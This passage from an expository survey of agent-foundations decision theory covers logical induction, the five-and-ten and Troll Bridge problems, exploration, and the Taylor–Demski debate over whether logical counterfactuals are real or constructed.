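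Soares and Fallenstein had considered the possibility that no satisfactory account exists. Designers might then have an AI system work out which decision theory people would have chosen with more time to think, though Soares and Fallenstein noted that the designers would still have to trust the system to make that decision well.

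## Learning the consequences of untaken actions, and the Troll Bridge problem, 2016 to 2019

An agent that could learn from experience what its actions lead to might not need a definition of the correct logical counterfactual. A cart that has taken many south roads can roughly predict what the next one will be like. But the cart's program can apply that experience through conditional probabilities only if it is still uncertain of its own output, and ordinary probability theory rules out that uncertainty for an agent that knows its own code. Researchers first needed a way to assign probabilities to logical facts that a reasoner has not yet worked out.

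### Prices for mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The algorithm is modelled as a market. Each statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 0.3, traders can buy or sell its shares for 30 cents. The algorithm sets new prices every day, while a theorem prover slowly publishes the statements it has proved.

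A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders, and it doesn't have to interpret the statements it trades. If a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 40, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and is guaranteed to collect a dollar. The inductor has to set its prices so that no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Running in polynomial time means roughly that the time a trader needs to work out its orders does not grow too fast from day to day.

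The requirement is a weaker form of one that philosophers have long argued for, that a rational agent's probabilities should not allow a Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money whatever happens. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book against anyone who is ignorant of a logical fact the bookmaker knows, so only a reasoner that knew all of logic could meet the old requirement. An ordinary computer program can meet the weaker one, though much too slowly to be useful in practice.

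Logical inductors learn patterns well before they can check individual cases. If there is no fast way to predict the distant digits of pi, the inductor comes to assign a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that a given one is a 7. It also learns its own current probabilities, which are prices in a simulated market. This could have caused a paradox, because a statement can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. The definition requires their orders to change continuously with the price, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

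None of this guarantees sensible logical counterfactuals. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, non-modular elliptic curves would exist. The theorem was still unproved, so a logical inductor would have had to give some probability to its being false, and Garrabrant and colleagues think the inductor's probabilities conditional on that would probably have been reasonable too. But once a proof exists, the probability that the theorem is false goes to 0, and they could prove nothing about the probabilities conditional on its being false. The same problem arises for actions an agent does not take, because the probability that it takes them also goes to 0.

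### Bets that never come due

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, built an agent on a logical inductor and gave it the five-and-ten problem once a day. Taking the five-dollar bill has a utility of 0.5, and taking the ten has a utility of 1. Each day the agent uses the inductor's current prices to calculate the expected utility conditional on taking each bill. It takes the five if the five has the higher expected utility, and the ten otherwise. After enough days, it ought to be taking the ten.

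It may never do so, because of how conditional bets work. To bet on B given A at a price of p, a trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells p shares of A. If A turns out true, the trader gains 1 − p when B is true and loses p when it is false. If A turns out false, all the shares are worthless and the bet is void.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It places conditional bets that hold the expected utility of the five near 0.5 and that of the ten near 0, so the agent takes the five. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the five are accurate and its bets about the ten are void when the agent doesn't take the ten. It can do the same tomorrow. Traders with better information about the ten don't have enough money to move the price, and they can't earn more by being right, because their bets are void too. The market still counts as a logical inductor.

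In the earlier version of the five-and-ten problem, the agent's refusal to take the ten made a bad conditional true, while here the refusal prevents anyone from testing a bad expectation.

Garrabrant showed that some logical inductors behave like this, but not that a typical one would. When a reader asked whether the wealthy trader was representative of the difficulty, Sam Eisenstat, who also studies these agents, answered that the dynamics are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. He also noted that this example has a fix, because it is easy to prove that taking the ten yields a utility of 1, and an inductor that always respected what had already been proved would price the conditional bets correctly. The obstacle matters when the agent cannot prove a decision's consequences and has to generalize from past cases, as the cart does with its roads.

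The same reader suggested giving extra money, before each decision, to traders who would bet that every action had some chance of happening. Eisenstat answered that this would not make the dominant trader lose money. That trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the neglected action, and it is not enough for the market to expect the agent to take it. Benson-Tilsen described a scheme that rewards traders for predicting what each action would lead to, but thought it probably suffered from spurious counterfactuals too.

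### Exploring at random

The obvious remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with a small probability, ε, at moments it cannot foresee. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes a bill whenever the probability that it will do so, according to the market's prices, falls below ε. This rule resembles the chicken rule, but requires only near-certainty that the agent won't take the bill, rather than a proof.

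Now, when the market's probability that the agent will take the five gets close to 1, the agent takes the ten, which settles the dominant trader's bets that the ten is worthless. The trader loses money each time, and traders who valued the ten correctly gain it. In the long run the agent takes the ten on all but a fraction ε of days.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew that today was an ordinary day, it could treat ordinary days as a separate category and ignore everything it had learned on days when it explored. It would then have no evidence about what the ten is worth on an ordinary day, and the original problem would return.

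Exploration is also dangerous. Demski (2021) observes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent that explores would eventually press a button that destroyed the world if it had one.

### Stealing once and being a thief

Even when exploration is harmless, its results can mislead. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants to hire someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. Everyone explores at random, so the interviewer may be unable to predict an exploratory theft, or may see no point in punishing an anomaly. The agent therefore tends to profit when it steals at random. If it concludes that stealing is profitable and starts to steal regularly, the interviewer will see that in the code and hire someone else.

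The agent's records are accurate, because those thefts did benefit it. But they show what happens when an agent that does not normally steal does so unexpectedly, and the agent wanted to know what would happen if it were the kind of agent that steals.

Garrabrant gives a version with numbers. The agent again chooses between the five and the ten, but it also receives 100 times the probability that the market assigned to its taking the five. (Garrabrant divides the total by a thousand, which makes no difference to the choice.) If ε is 0.01, the payoffs at the two extremes are:

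| Market's probability that the agent takes the five | Agent takes the five | Agent takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

An agent that nearly always takes the five gets 104 on an ordinary day and 109 when it explores. An agent that nearly always takes the ten gets 11 on an ordinary day and 6 when it explores. In both cases the agent observes that taking the ten yields 5 more, so it learns to take the ten and gets 11 on most days instead of 104.

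This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows only as much as the agent does. The agent chooses by conditional expectation, as EDT prescribes, but makes the choice that CDT would make, because it already knows the market's probability and its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. A defender of CDT would say that the agent has learned correctly, since the prediction is fixed by the time it chooses and the ten is worth 5 more. But an agent that reliably took the five would still have done better, and this agent never learns that by exploring one day at a time.

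In 2021 Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied reinforcement learning programs that learn from rewards by estimating the value of each action. They proved that, in problems like Newcomb's, such a program can settle on a policy only if the actions it chooses are the best ones given that it has that policy. Always taking the five fails this condition, because once the predictor predicts the five, taking the ten gives a higher reward.

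### What the agent would have done with other information

A predictor that can foresee the explorations removes this difficulty, because it rewards the agent for taking the five when it explores, and the data then favor the five. Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even with such a predictor. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and the predictor does not. The agent gets the value of the bill it takes. If the coin landed heads, it also gets 100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the five on tails.

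The best policy is to take the ten on heads and the five on tails. Ignoring exploration, this pays 110 on heads and 5 on tails, an average of 57.5. The agent instead learns to take the ten both times, which averages 10. On tails there is no bonus, so the ten pays more. On heads the bonus depends on what the agent would have done on tails, which it can no longer affect. The agent therefore never learns the value of the better policy by trying a different bill after seeing the coin.

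Garrabrant thinks this situation is common. Someone who might one day have a secret to keep can benefit from refusing to answer certain questions even when they have nothing to hide, and poker players bluff for similar reasons. Before the toss, the agent would want to commit to taking the five on tails, so it would have a reason to replace its own decision procedure. UDT would choose the better policy, because it evaluates policies by the probabilities the agent had before it saw the coin. But nobody knew how to combine UDT with a logical inductor, which has no initial set of probabilities for the agent to go back to.

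### Troll Bridge

In these cases the agent lacked the right kind of experience. In Troll Bridge, a problem based on results from Eisenstat, an agent that reasons logically can reject an action regardless of its prior beliefs about that action. The agent can cross a bridge or stay put, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying, and −10 if the bridge explodes.

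The agent follows three rules, in this order:

- If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses.
- If it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays if there is a tie.

The first two rules are a chicken rule for probabilities. They ensure that neither expectation is 0/0 whenever the agent compares them. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

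The agent also respects logic, meaning that it assigns probability 1 to whatever its proof system proves and 0 to whatever the system disproves. If it gives everything else a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the first rule applies only when the system has proved that the agent will not cross. In that case the agent crosses, and the system can prove that too, so the system is inconsistent. An agent with a consistent system would therefore seem to be safe from the troll.

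Let T be the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". The agent's proof system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that T is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. Because the agent respects logic, it is certain of T. If it compares the two actions, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so the third rule makes it stay.
3. The second rule never makes it cross either, so it must have crossed because of the first rule.
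4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if T is provable, then crossing does lead to a payoff of −10, which is what T says.
6. The system has now proved "if T is provable, then T". By Löb's theorem, it proves T.

The agent is therefore certain that crossing would give it a utility of −10, so it doesn't cross. The chicken rule had protected agents from spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but the proof here depends on that rule. Dropping the rule would make the earlier spurious proofs possible again.

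The proof does not use the probability the agent assigns to its proof system being inconsistent. If the agent put that probability at 1 percent and treated it as the chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the agent uses the probability of an explosion given that it crosses, which it has proved is 1, so it would stay even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

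The Troll Bridge agent reasons much like the agent that goes right only when a cosmic ray has damaged it. Both expect to take the unusual action only if something has gone wrong with them, so both expect that action to turn out badly. The cosmic ray example assumed that only damage would send the agent right, whereas the Troll Bridge agent proves the corresponding claim about itself.

Some readers found the refusal sensible. An agent that acts only on what it can prove cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. Someone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would also be right to expect an explosion. But an agent that weighs probabilities should be able to take a small risk, and judging an action by what it would reveal about the agent's own sanity is odd. A chess player who made the same mistake might see a queen sacrifice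 that forces checkmate in four moves, but reject it because only weak players put their queen in danger and a weak player would bungle the next three moves. The player's only reason to expect to bungle them is that the first move looks weak.

A program with the single instruction "cross" would get 10. Comparing the agent with this program is not quite fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because the outcome depends on why the agent crosses as well as whether it does. But the troll punishes only a reason for crossing that an agent with consistent logic never has, so it is hard to blame the agent's loss on the troll alone.

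### A troll that punishes exploration

In a simpler problem that is easily confused with Troll Bridge, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. Suppose the agent is a reinforcement learner that averages past rewards and does not use proofs. If its initial estimate for crossing is high, it crosses deliberately, gets 10, and continues to cross. If the estimate is low, it crosses only when it explores, and the explosions keep the estimate low. Demski considers this a real weakness of exploration, but a less severe one than Troll Bridge, because the result depends on the learner's initial estimate.

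If the troll also blew up the bridge whenever an agent without a record of safe crossings tried to cross, no learner could succeed, since it would need a safe crossing to begin the record. But refusing to cross would be reasonable, because every attempt would end in an explosion. The original Troll Bridge problem is more troubling because the agent refuses whatever its prior, even though it seems it could cross safely. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that an agent could escape the problem by keeping its counterfactual expectations distinct from its conditional ones.

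Adding exploration to the logical agent doesn't help if the troll punishes exploratory crossings too. If T is provable, the agent crosses only by exploring or by the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up in both cases, so the proof still works. The argument is also meant to apply to an agent that uses a logical inductor. Such an agent might cross deliberately for years, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again. The published account of Troll Bridge leaves out the details of this case. Some readers doubt that Löb's theorem applies to an agent that can check only finitely many proofs. But the five-and-ten agent's search is also limited, and the theorem applies to it once the search is long enough.

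If the argument does carry over, the agent's record of safe crossings does not protect it. The agent disregards all that evidence because of a conditional about the crossing it is now considering. The security guard makes the opposite error by trusting its record of profitable thefts when it could have worked out from its own code that a habit of stealing would be noticed.

Exploration teaches an agent what its actions are worth when the outcome depends only on the action, as when it chooses between two bills on a table. A random choice then has the same result as a deliberate one, so the agent can use one as evidence about the other. But the agent cannot use exploration to check that it is in such a situation. It would have to compare random and deliberate choices of the same action, and it never deliberately chooses the actions it needs to learn about. Its conclusions about those actions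 therefore depend partly on an assumption in its model about whether random and deliberate choices have the same result.

Demski and Garrabrant allow that there may be no "correct" counterfactuals, and that people may be fooling themselves by the way they set up decision problems. But they think that calling counterfactuals subjective does not remove the mystery, because intelligent agents in the real world do make decisions somehow, and nobody has explained how.

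## The argument that there is no fact to find, 2018 to 2020

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2020 that the search for correct logical counterfactuals rested on a mistake. Taylor considered two alternatives. On the first, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. On the second, policy-dependent source code, there can be such a fact, but an agent that had acted otherwise would have been running a different program.

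### The robot that reads its own code

In Taylor's example, a robot learns some physics and finds out that it is a robot with source code "A". It believes that it can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A on the observations it had at the time and gets X. But the robot remembers thinking that it could have taken Y, and it would like to agree with its earlier self. If it could have taken Y, then there is a possible world with the same laws of physics in which it does take Y, and in which A returns Y on the same observations. But A's output is a matter of computation, and the robot has just computed that it is X.

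We can set this out as an argument:

1. The robot does whatever its source code returns.
2. Its source code is A, and logic alone implies that A returns X on the observations the robot had.
3. If there is a fact about what would have happened had the robot taken Y, it is a fact about a world where the robot has the same source code and the same observations, and takes Y.
4. In such a world, A returns Y because the robot takes Y, and A also returns X because logic requires it. That is a contradiction.
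5. A contradictory world cannot make one claim about the results of Y true and a rival claim false.
6. Therefore, no fact settles what would have happened had the robot taken Y.

A counterfactual nonrealist accepts the conclusion. Someone who believes in policy-dependent source code rejects step 3.

### Testing the premises

The claim that the robot does whatever its code returns ignores hardware faults. In a coherent world, A could return X and a surge of current could jolt the robot's arm, making the robot do Y. There may well be a fact about what happens next, but it concerns the consequences of a fault, as in the cosmic-ray example, and a copy of the robot in the next room would still do X. It doesn't answer the robot's question, which was what would have followed from deciding on Y.

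One of Taylor's readers objected that the argument assumes a lot, including determinism and a robot that knows its code perfectly. Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals matter most under exactly those conditions. A robot that is unsure of its code can consider taking Y without thinking about impossible worlds.

The same reader pointed out that people consider hypothetical situations all the time without contradiction. They keep the hypothesis separate from their beliefs about what really happened. This works for a vase that did not break, because an unbroken vase conflicts only with the actual facts. Taylor replied that the robot's hypothesis conflicts with itself. Anyone reasoning about the imagined world can run A there and get X without using any facts from ours.

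Step 5 is less secure. Taylor defended it by saying that nobody had given a good account of logically incoherent worlds, and that in a sense nobody could, because enough reasoning about such a world will reach a contradiction. Philosophers who believe in impossible worlds would reply that a contradiction is a problem only if we let everything follow from it. Kocurek and Jerzak offer another account in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, in which a conditional with a logically impossible if-clause can shift the meaning of logical words. They compare such conditionals with others that shift how we classify things, such as "if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets", where we leave the solar system as it is and change what counts as a planet.

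So accounts exist, but this one probably would not help the robot. If "A returns Y" is true because some of its words have changed their meaning, the robot in the story is still doing X, so the robot learns nothing about what Y would have brought it. Williamson counts all such conditionals as true, which does not help either. Step 5 therefore holds in a weaker form. Nobody has shown how an impossible world could support one payoff for Y over another unless someone builds that choice in first.

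### Does the argument prove too much?

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which requires the robot to have the same source code in the imagined world. If nobody struck a particular match last night and the laws of nature are deterministic, then those laws and the state of the world a thousand years ago together imply that nobody struck it. A world with the same laws, the same distant past and a struck match is then as contradictory as a world where A returns Y. If we had to keep both the laws and the past the same, there would be no fact about whether the match would have lit, and the argument would rule out ordinary counterfactuals as well as logical ones.

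But we don't have to keep both the laws and the past exactly the same. We can imagine a tiny violation of the laws, as Lewis did, or a slightly different past. Either change is counterintuitive. According to *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, people tend to think that if they had chosen differently, no law would have been violated and the universe would have started out the same. But the laws and the starting conditions could have been different without contradiction, so each change gives us a coherent world. The output of A on given observations could not have been different, so the argument about A's output doesn't carry over to the match.

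It also means the robot could have acted differently, because if we may change the past so that the match is struck, we may also change it so that the robot has a program other than A. Anyone who uses the argument and forbids such changes must give up the counterfactual about the match as well. If they allow the changes, they have shown only that the fact about Y cannot concern a robot that runs A correctly on the same observations. Taylor's stated motivation for policy-dependent source code was to reject logical counterfactuals while remaining a realist about some others.

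### How a nonrealist agent chooses

A nonrealist robot still has to pick an action. It picks one by comparing material conditionals about X and Y before it has worked out what A returns, much as Slepnev's agent does with proofs.

Taylor's examples in *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism* involve an agent that believes it runs on a computer, C, in the sense that its own observations and actions always match C's. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent reasons that if it chooses the ten-dollar bill, C does too, and C's arm will soon be holding the bill, so the agent gets ten dollars. The same reasoning gives five dollars for the five, so the agent takes the ten. Taylor ties the meaning of these conditionals to a test that the agent is able to run, even if it never does. The agent could refute "if I take the five, I get five dollars" by taking the five and getting something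 else.

The method also handles copies. Suppose a second computer starts in the same state as C and works in the same way. The agent gets 10 if the second computer cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. It deduces that the second computer will do whatever C does, so it expects 10 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. CDT would consider a change to C's action alone, whereas Taylor's agent considers "my action", which it believes is the action of both machines. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. Like EDT, it also pays the honest predictor in the termite case, which many people regard as a mistake.

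Once the robot knows that it took X, its conditionals about Y become trivial. Some English conditionals have a similar problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "If Bob danced, Leland danced" sounds wrong after "Bob never danced", but "If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced" sounds fine. People use the second form when they regret a decision or try to learn from it, and a nonrealist has to explain what they are doing. Perhaps they are reporting what they could have deduced before they chose, or applying a general rule about what such actions tend to lead to.

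Philosophy has a precedent for rejecting such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* points out that Ernest Adams, who introduced the Oswald and Kennedy sentences, denied that conditionals are true or false. He claimed only that some are justified and others are not. On his view, a robot could be justified in expecting five dollars if it takes the five, even if no fact makes that expectation correct. Taylor's conditionals do have truth values, but these become useless once the robot knows what it did.

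### Two costs, and a third

Taylor acknowledged that spurious counterfactuals can mislead a nonrealist agent. Taylor thought such agents would probably need the chicken rule, and accepted that Troll Bridge would then be a problem for them. The decision theorist Chris Leong, in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, attributes the difficulty to the material conditional and does not consider it deep. A realist can accept this and look for the correct "if", but a nonrealist about actions holds that there is no fact about which "if" is correct, and so needs another reason to prefer one to the other.

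The other drawback is that judgments about an action vary with how much the judge knows. Suppose a slow robot takes the five-dollar bill, and an inspector with a much faster computer wants to know if that was a mistake. The inspector worked out the robot's choice long before the robot did, so for the inspector, "if the robot takes the ten, it gets ten dollars" and "if the robot takes the ten, it gets nothing" are both trivially true. Neither shows that the robot made a mistake. A second inspector who is still unsure what the robot will do can say that the ten is the better choice. Taylor called this a sort of relativism and worried that it made it hard for one agent to evaluate another's actions.

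A reader replied that there is nothing relative about it, because the judge who knows more is more right. That is usually true, as when a doctor who has seen a scan corrects one who hasn't. But the first inspector's extra knowledge makes it impossible to compare the bills, so it can't correct the second inspector's comparison. The first inspector could set that knowledge aside and judge the robot by what it was able to deduce at the time. That would make a verdict possible again, though not always the one we want, because a robot that had deduced a spurious conditional about the ten would pass.

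A third drawback appears in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent a million dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 10 = 499,995 dollars. After seeing heads, Taylor's agent uses conditionals that give paying a value of −10 dollars and refusing a value of 0, so it refuses, against the policy it would have chosen before the toss.

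### The happy dance problem

UDT avoids this reversal by choosing a policy before the agent observes anything. To compare policies by supposing each one in turn, the agent needs to know exactly what to suppose. In *Conditioning on Conditionals*, Garrabrant describes why this is difficult for an agent that follows EDT. The agent wants to suppose that it takes a certain action given an observation, without supposing that it has made the observation.

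The obvious candidate is a material conditional, and Demski shows what goes wrong with it in *The Happy Dance Problem*, a post whose ideas came mostly from Garrabrant. An agent may receive a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which it would rather avoid because dancing is embarrassing. Its values and its initial probabilities are:

| Outcome | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0 dollars | 0.5 |
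| Money, no dance | 1,000 dollars | 0.1 |
| Money and a dance | 900 dollars | 0.4 |

Supposing "if I get the money, I dance" as a material conditional only rules out the middle row. The probability of getting the money and dancing rises to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, so the policy is worth 400 dollars. Supposing "if I get the money, I don't dance" rules out the bottom row. The probability of getting the money falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, so the policy is worth about 167 dollars. The agent therefore plans to dance, because refusing seems to make the money less likely. But nothing in the story connects the dance to the money. If the chance of getting the money stays at 0.5, dancing is worth 450 dollars and not dancing is worth 500.

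A reader objected that a good updateless agent would never dance, so it should not start out expecting to. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem with the setup, but showed that changing the numbers need not help. If the agent is certain that it will dance whenever it gets the money, then supposing that it won't dance leaves only the row with no money. Refusing therefore looks worthless. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent's bad expectation leads it to act in a way that makes the expectation correct.

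Garrabrant's earlier proposal was to keep the probability of the money fixed and set the probability of dancing, given the money, to 0 or 1. This gives the right answer about the dance. It fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where the box is transparent and the predictor fills it only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full, because there the policy should change the probability of the money. The table above could describe either situation, so the agent can't determine which one it is in from a probability distribution over what it sees and does.

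Demski describes a solution that adds a basic kind of counterfactual about what the agent's code does on different inputs. "If the agent were to see the money, it would dance" can then be true or false even when no money arrives. In the happy dance problem, the truth of that statement is unrelated to whether the money comes, so supposing it is true leaves the chance of money at 0.5. In the transparent-box problem, the two are related because the predictor examines the code. Demski admits that it is unclear where an agent would get its beliefs about that relation, which leaves these counterfactuals almost as mysterious as what they replaced.

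Demski raised the example as an objection to Taylor's version of nonrealism. Taylor answered that an agent deciding whether to dance has already seen the money, so it compares 900 with 1,000 and doesn't dance. Demski accepted this reply, but it works only for agents that update on what they see, and those agents refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

They also disagreed about whether a nonrealist may treat the agent as a function from observations to actions. Demski counts a counterfactual as real if it can be true or false whether or not its if-clause holds. "On tails, the program pays" passes that test, since it can be false even when the coin lands heads. Demski therefore thinks that anyone who writes the agent as a function has already accepted facts about situations that never happen. Taylor replied that what a program returns on a given input is an ordinary logical fact. This seems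 right for the program, since we can run it on the input "tails" whatever the coin does. But the happy dance problem depends on what a predictor or a pile of money would do in response, and running the program doesn't show that.

### A different action, a different program

Taylor at first preferred policy-dependent source code because it seemed to avoid all three drawbacks. Two different policies can't come from the same code. So if the robot's policy had been to take Y on seeing that its code is A, its code would have been something else, perhaps "B", and it would not have seen A. The robot's mistake was to imagine a different choice while holding fixed what it had seen about itself. In a comment on *$1000 USD prize Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals*, Taylor summed up the view as "your choice of policy should affect your anticipation of your own source code."

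Suppose that the robot reads the name of its own code and then takes either the five-dollar bill or the ten. With code A, it reads "A" and takes the ten. Now it considers another policy, which takes the five on reading "A" and the ten on reading "B". Code A does not have this policy, so let B be a program that does. A robot running B reads "B" and takes the ten, so the new policy earns ten dollars even though it would take the five on reading "A". To imagine leaving with the five, the robot has to consider a program that takes the five on reading that program's own name.

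This breaks the usual assumption that what an agent sees depends only on its earlier actions, because here it depends on the whole policy, including choices the agent has yet to make. But the imagined world contains no contradiction. Taylor argued that the chicken rule also becomes unnecessary. A spurious proof relies on A returning X, and an agent that supposes it takes Y no longer supposes that its code is A.

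Demski doubted that this was an improvement. The programmers wrote A for certain reasons, so a world where the robot has code B may conflict with what they were doing. Taylor accepted that the change would spread backward in time. A robot that found it had code B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, and that this resulted from different random events, different initial conditions or even different physical laws, none of which is logically impossible.

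It is also unclear which program B should be. One reader suggested a copy of A changed only so that it returns Y in this situation, and Taylor agreed that this was one option. Another reader objected that many programs return Y, and that the answer to "what would have happened?" may depend on which one we pick. Taylor granted this but said the choice makes no difference in most decision problems. In the problems where it does, this view does not supply the facts it was meant to restore.

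### An exception to its own rule

Demski's main objection concerns an agent that faces the same choice every day. Going left always pays 10 and going right always pays 5, and the agent has learned to go left. To evaluate going right today, it must imagine having a program that goes right despite what it has learned. Perhaps such a program would come from a world where this choice almost never comes up and going right is likely to pay 100. The agent might then go right because of how good that world looks.

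He made the worry more concrete with a series of possible programs. The Nth program normally goes left, but after at least N turns, it goes right if it has gone right no more than 1/N of the time. Suppose that one in ten of the worlds that produce such odd programs offers far more than the agent can get in reality. We should then expect one of the first ten or so programs to be in such a world. Whenever the real agent's share of right turns fell to a tenth, it could act exactly as that program does, and going right would look very attractive. The agent would never settle into going left more than about 90 percent of the time, and at that rate it would average 9.5 a day when it could easily have 10. Demski said that he was being loose about how such an agent might reason.

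Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals lead to an even stranger world. Say the agent tries to maximize a quantity U, which is higher the more it goes left. If it imagines going right on the tenth turn, it can suppose that going right maximizes U after all, that it is really maximizing something else, or that it is not a maximizer. A logical counterfactual keeps the program the same, so it requires the first supposition. The other two are easier to believe, because an agent's idea of what it maximizes can differ from what its behavior shows.

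This is a good reason to think that an agent that went right would be a different sort of agent, but it doesn't answer Demski's question of why the payoffs in that agent's world should matter in this one. Taylor expected the view to have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat an action as evidence about what sort of agent one is. An agent that goes right to resemble a lucky program is close to one that pays the predictor to get good news about termites. We could avoid this by changing only the program, as in the one-change copy of A. But then the programmers would have written A while the robot ran B, and we would need a small violation of the laws to explain the difference, as we did for the match. Demski found the approach more plausible after the exchange, but still expected it to fail on his example.

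Later in 2020, after modeling the five-and-ten problem in a different logic, Taylor also came to have doubts and moved back toward nonrealism, though without much confidence. She worried that policy-dependent source code needs a collection of deterministic universes, one for each program the robot might have had, when the robot lives in only one.

### Whether "subjective" explains anything

Nonrealists still have to answer an objection from Demski and Garrabrant, who granted that there may be no "correct" counterfactuals but thought that calling them "subjective, invented by the agent" did not explain how agents decide.

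Suppose two robots at identical tables each choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. One takes the ten. The other takes the five, having proved that the ten would get it nothing. A nonrealist says that neither robot has discovered a fact about the bill it left behind. It is then hard to say what is wrong with the second robot, since its conditional is true and its proof is valid. A nonrealist can say that it ended up with less money than the first robot, because both robots exist and both results happened. But we can't use this to criticize the second robot's choice without saying that it would have had ten dollars if it had taken the ten.

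Designers avoid this problem by comparing robots before they build one. Several designs are still possible at that point, so they can use nonrealism without difficulty. The robot has to do something similar from the inside, and knowing that it invents its counterfactuals isn't enough to determine which inventions will lead it to take the ten.

Taylor's derivation in the five-and-ten problem partly answers this challenge. It describes how an agent can reason from beliefs about its computer to taking the ten-dollar bill, without using any facts about untaken actions. But it does not explain why this procedure should be safe from spurious conditionals, and the chicken rule that protects it leads to Troll Bridge. The challenge therefore does not refute nonrealism as a claim about what the world contains, but nonrealism does not fully explain how an agent decides. Realists face much the same challenge.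 Even if there were a fact about what would have happened had the robot taken the ten-dollar bill it left on the table, the robot could not observe that fact, and realists would still have to explain how it forms good beliefs about it.

Demski's reply to Taylor suggests that an agent could treat its conditional probabilities as basic, instead of calculating them by dividing one probability by another. The agent would then have a definite expectation even for an action it was certain not to take, and Demski claimed that such an agent could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. But if almost nothing constrains those basic expectations, an agent could just as well expect to get nothing by taking the ten dollars. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looked for the missing constraints in the conditions that make a set of beliefs coherent.

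## What could make a constructed counterfactual rational, 2021

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021), Demski proposed rules for an agent's basic expectations about actions it does not take. He wrote that the problem of counterfactuals had seemed "mostly settled" to him for about a year, apart from some mathematics. He had not yet built a theory that met his requirements.

### Rules without right answers

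Demski took the central idea from Sam Eisenstat, who had used the Troll Bridge problem to argue that agents should choose by counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities. Demski long resisted this argument because he could not see how anyone would identify the correct counterfactuals, but he gradually realized that Eisenstat did not think an agent needed correct ones.

Constructed counterfactuals can be compared to probabilities. One person may think rain tomorrow is 60 percent likely and another 30 percent, and the axioms of probability allow both. But the axioms require the first person to give "no rain" 40 percent. A common defense of this requirement is the Dutch book argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a bet with a stake S and a price qS. The buyer gains S − qS if the statement is true and loses qS if it is false. Someone who gives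 60 percent to both "rain" and "no rain" will pay 60 cents for a one-dollar bet on each, spending $1.20 to collect exactly one dollar whether or not it rains.

On the subjective theory of counterfactuals, agents may rationally hold a very wide range of beliefs about what would happen if they took actions they don't take. The theorist's job is to find the few rules those beliefs must obey. Demski thinks that people who look for the correct logical counterfactual are making the same mistake that someone would be making if they tried to invent probability theory by first working out the objectively correct beliefs for each situation.

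The analogy shows that a subject can have rules without a single right answer for each case. It explains less well how people come to trust their answers, because tomorrow's weather will settle the bet on rain, but no later event can settle a bet on what the ten-dollar bill would have been worth to an agent that took the five.

In another discussion, Demski suggested that counterfactuals are "constructed rather than real", which he called subtly different from "subjective". Calling them subjective means that two rational agents may hold different ones, while calling them constructed is a claim about where the whole idea comes from. The rules of chess, for example, are constructed without being subjective, since people made them up but two players can't each have their own. Demski's own example is the utility function, which assigns a number to everything a person might want. Nobody's actual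 preferences look much like one, but people invented utility functions while working out how to act well, and they keep them because they are useful for thinking about idealized preferences. He thinks counterfactuals may be similar, in which case people might one day drop them for a better tool.

### The smallest rule

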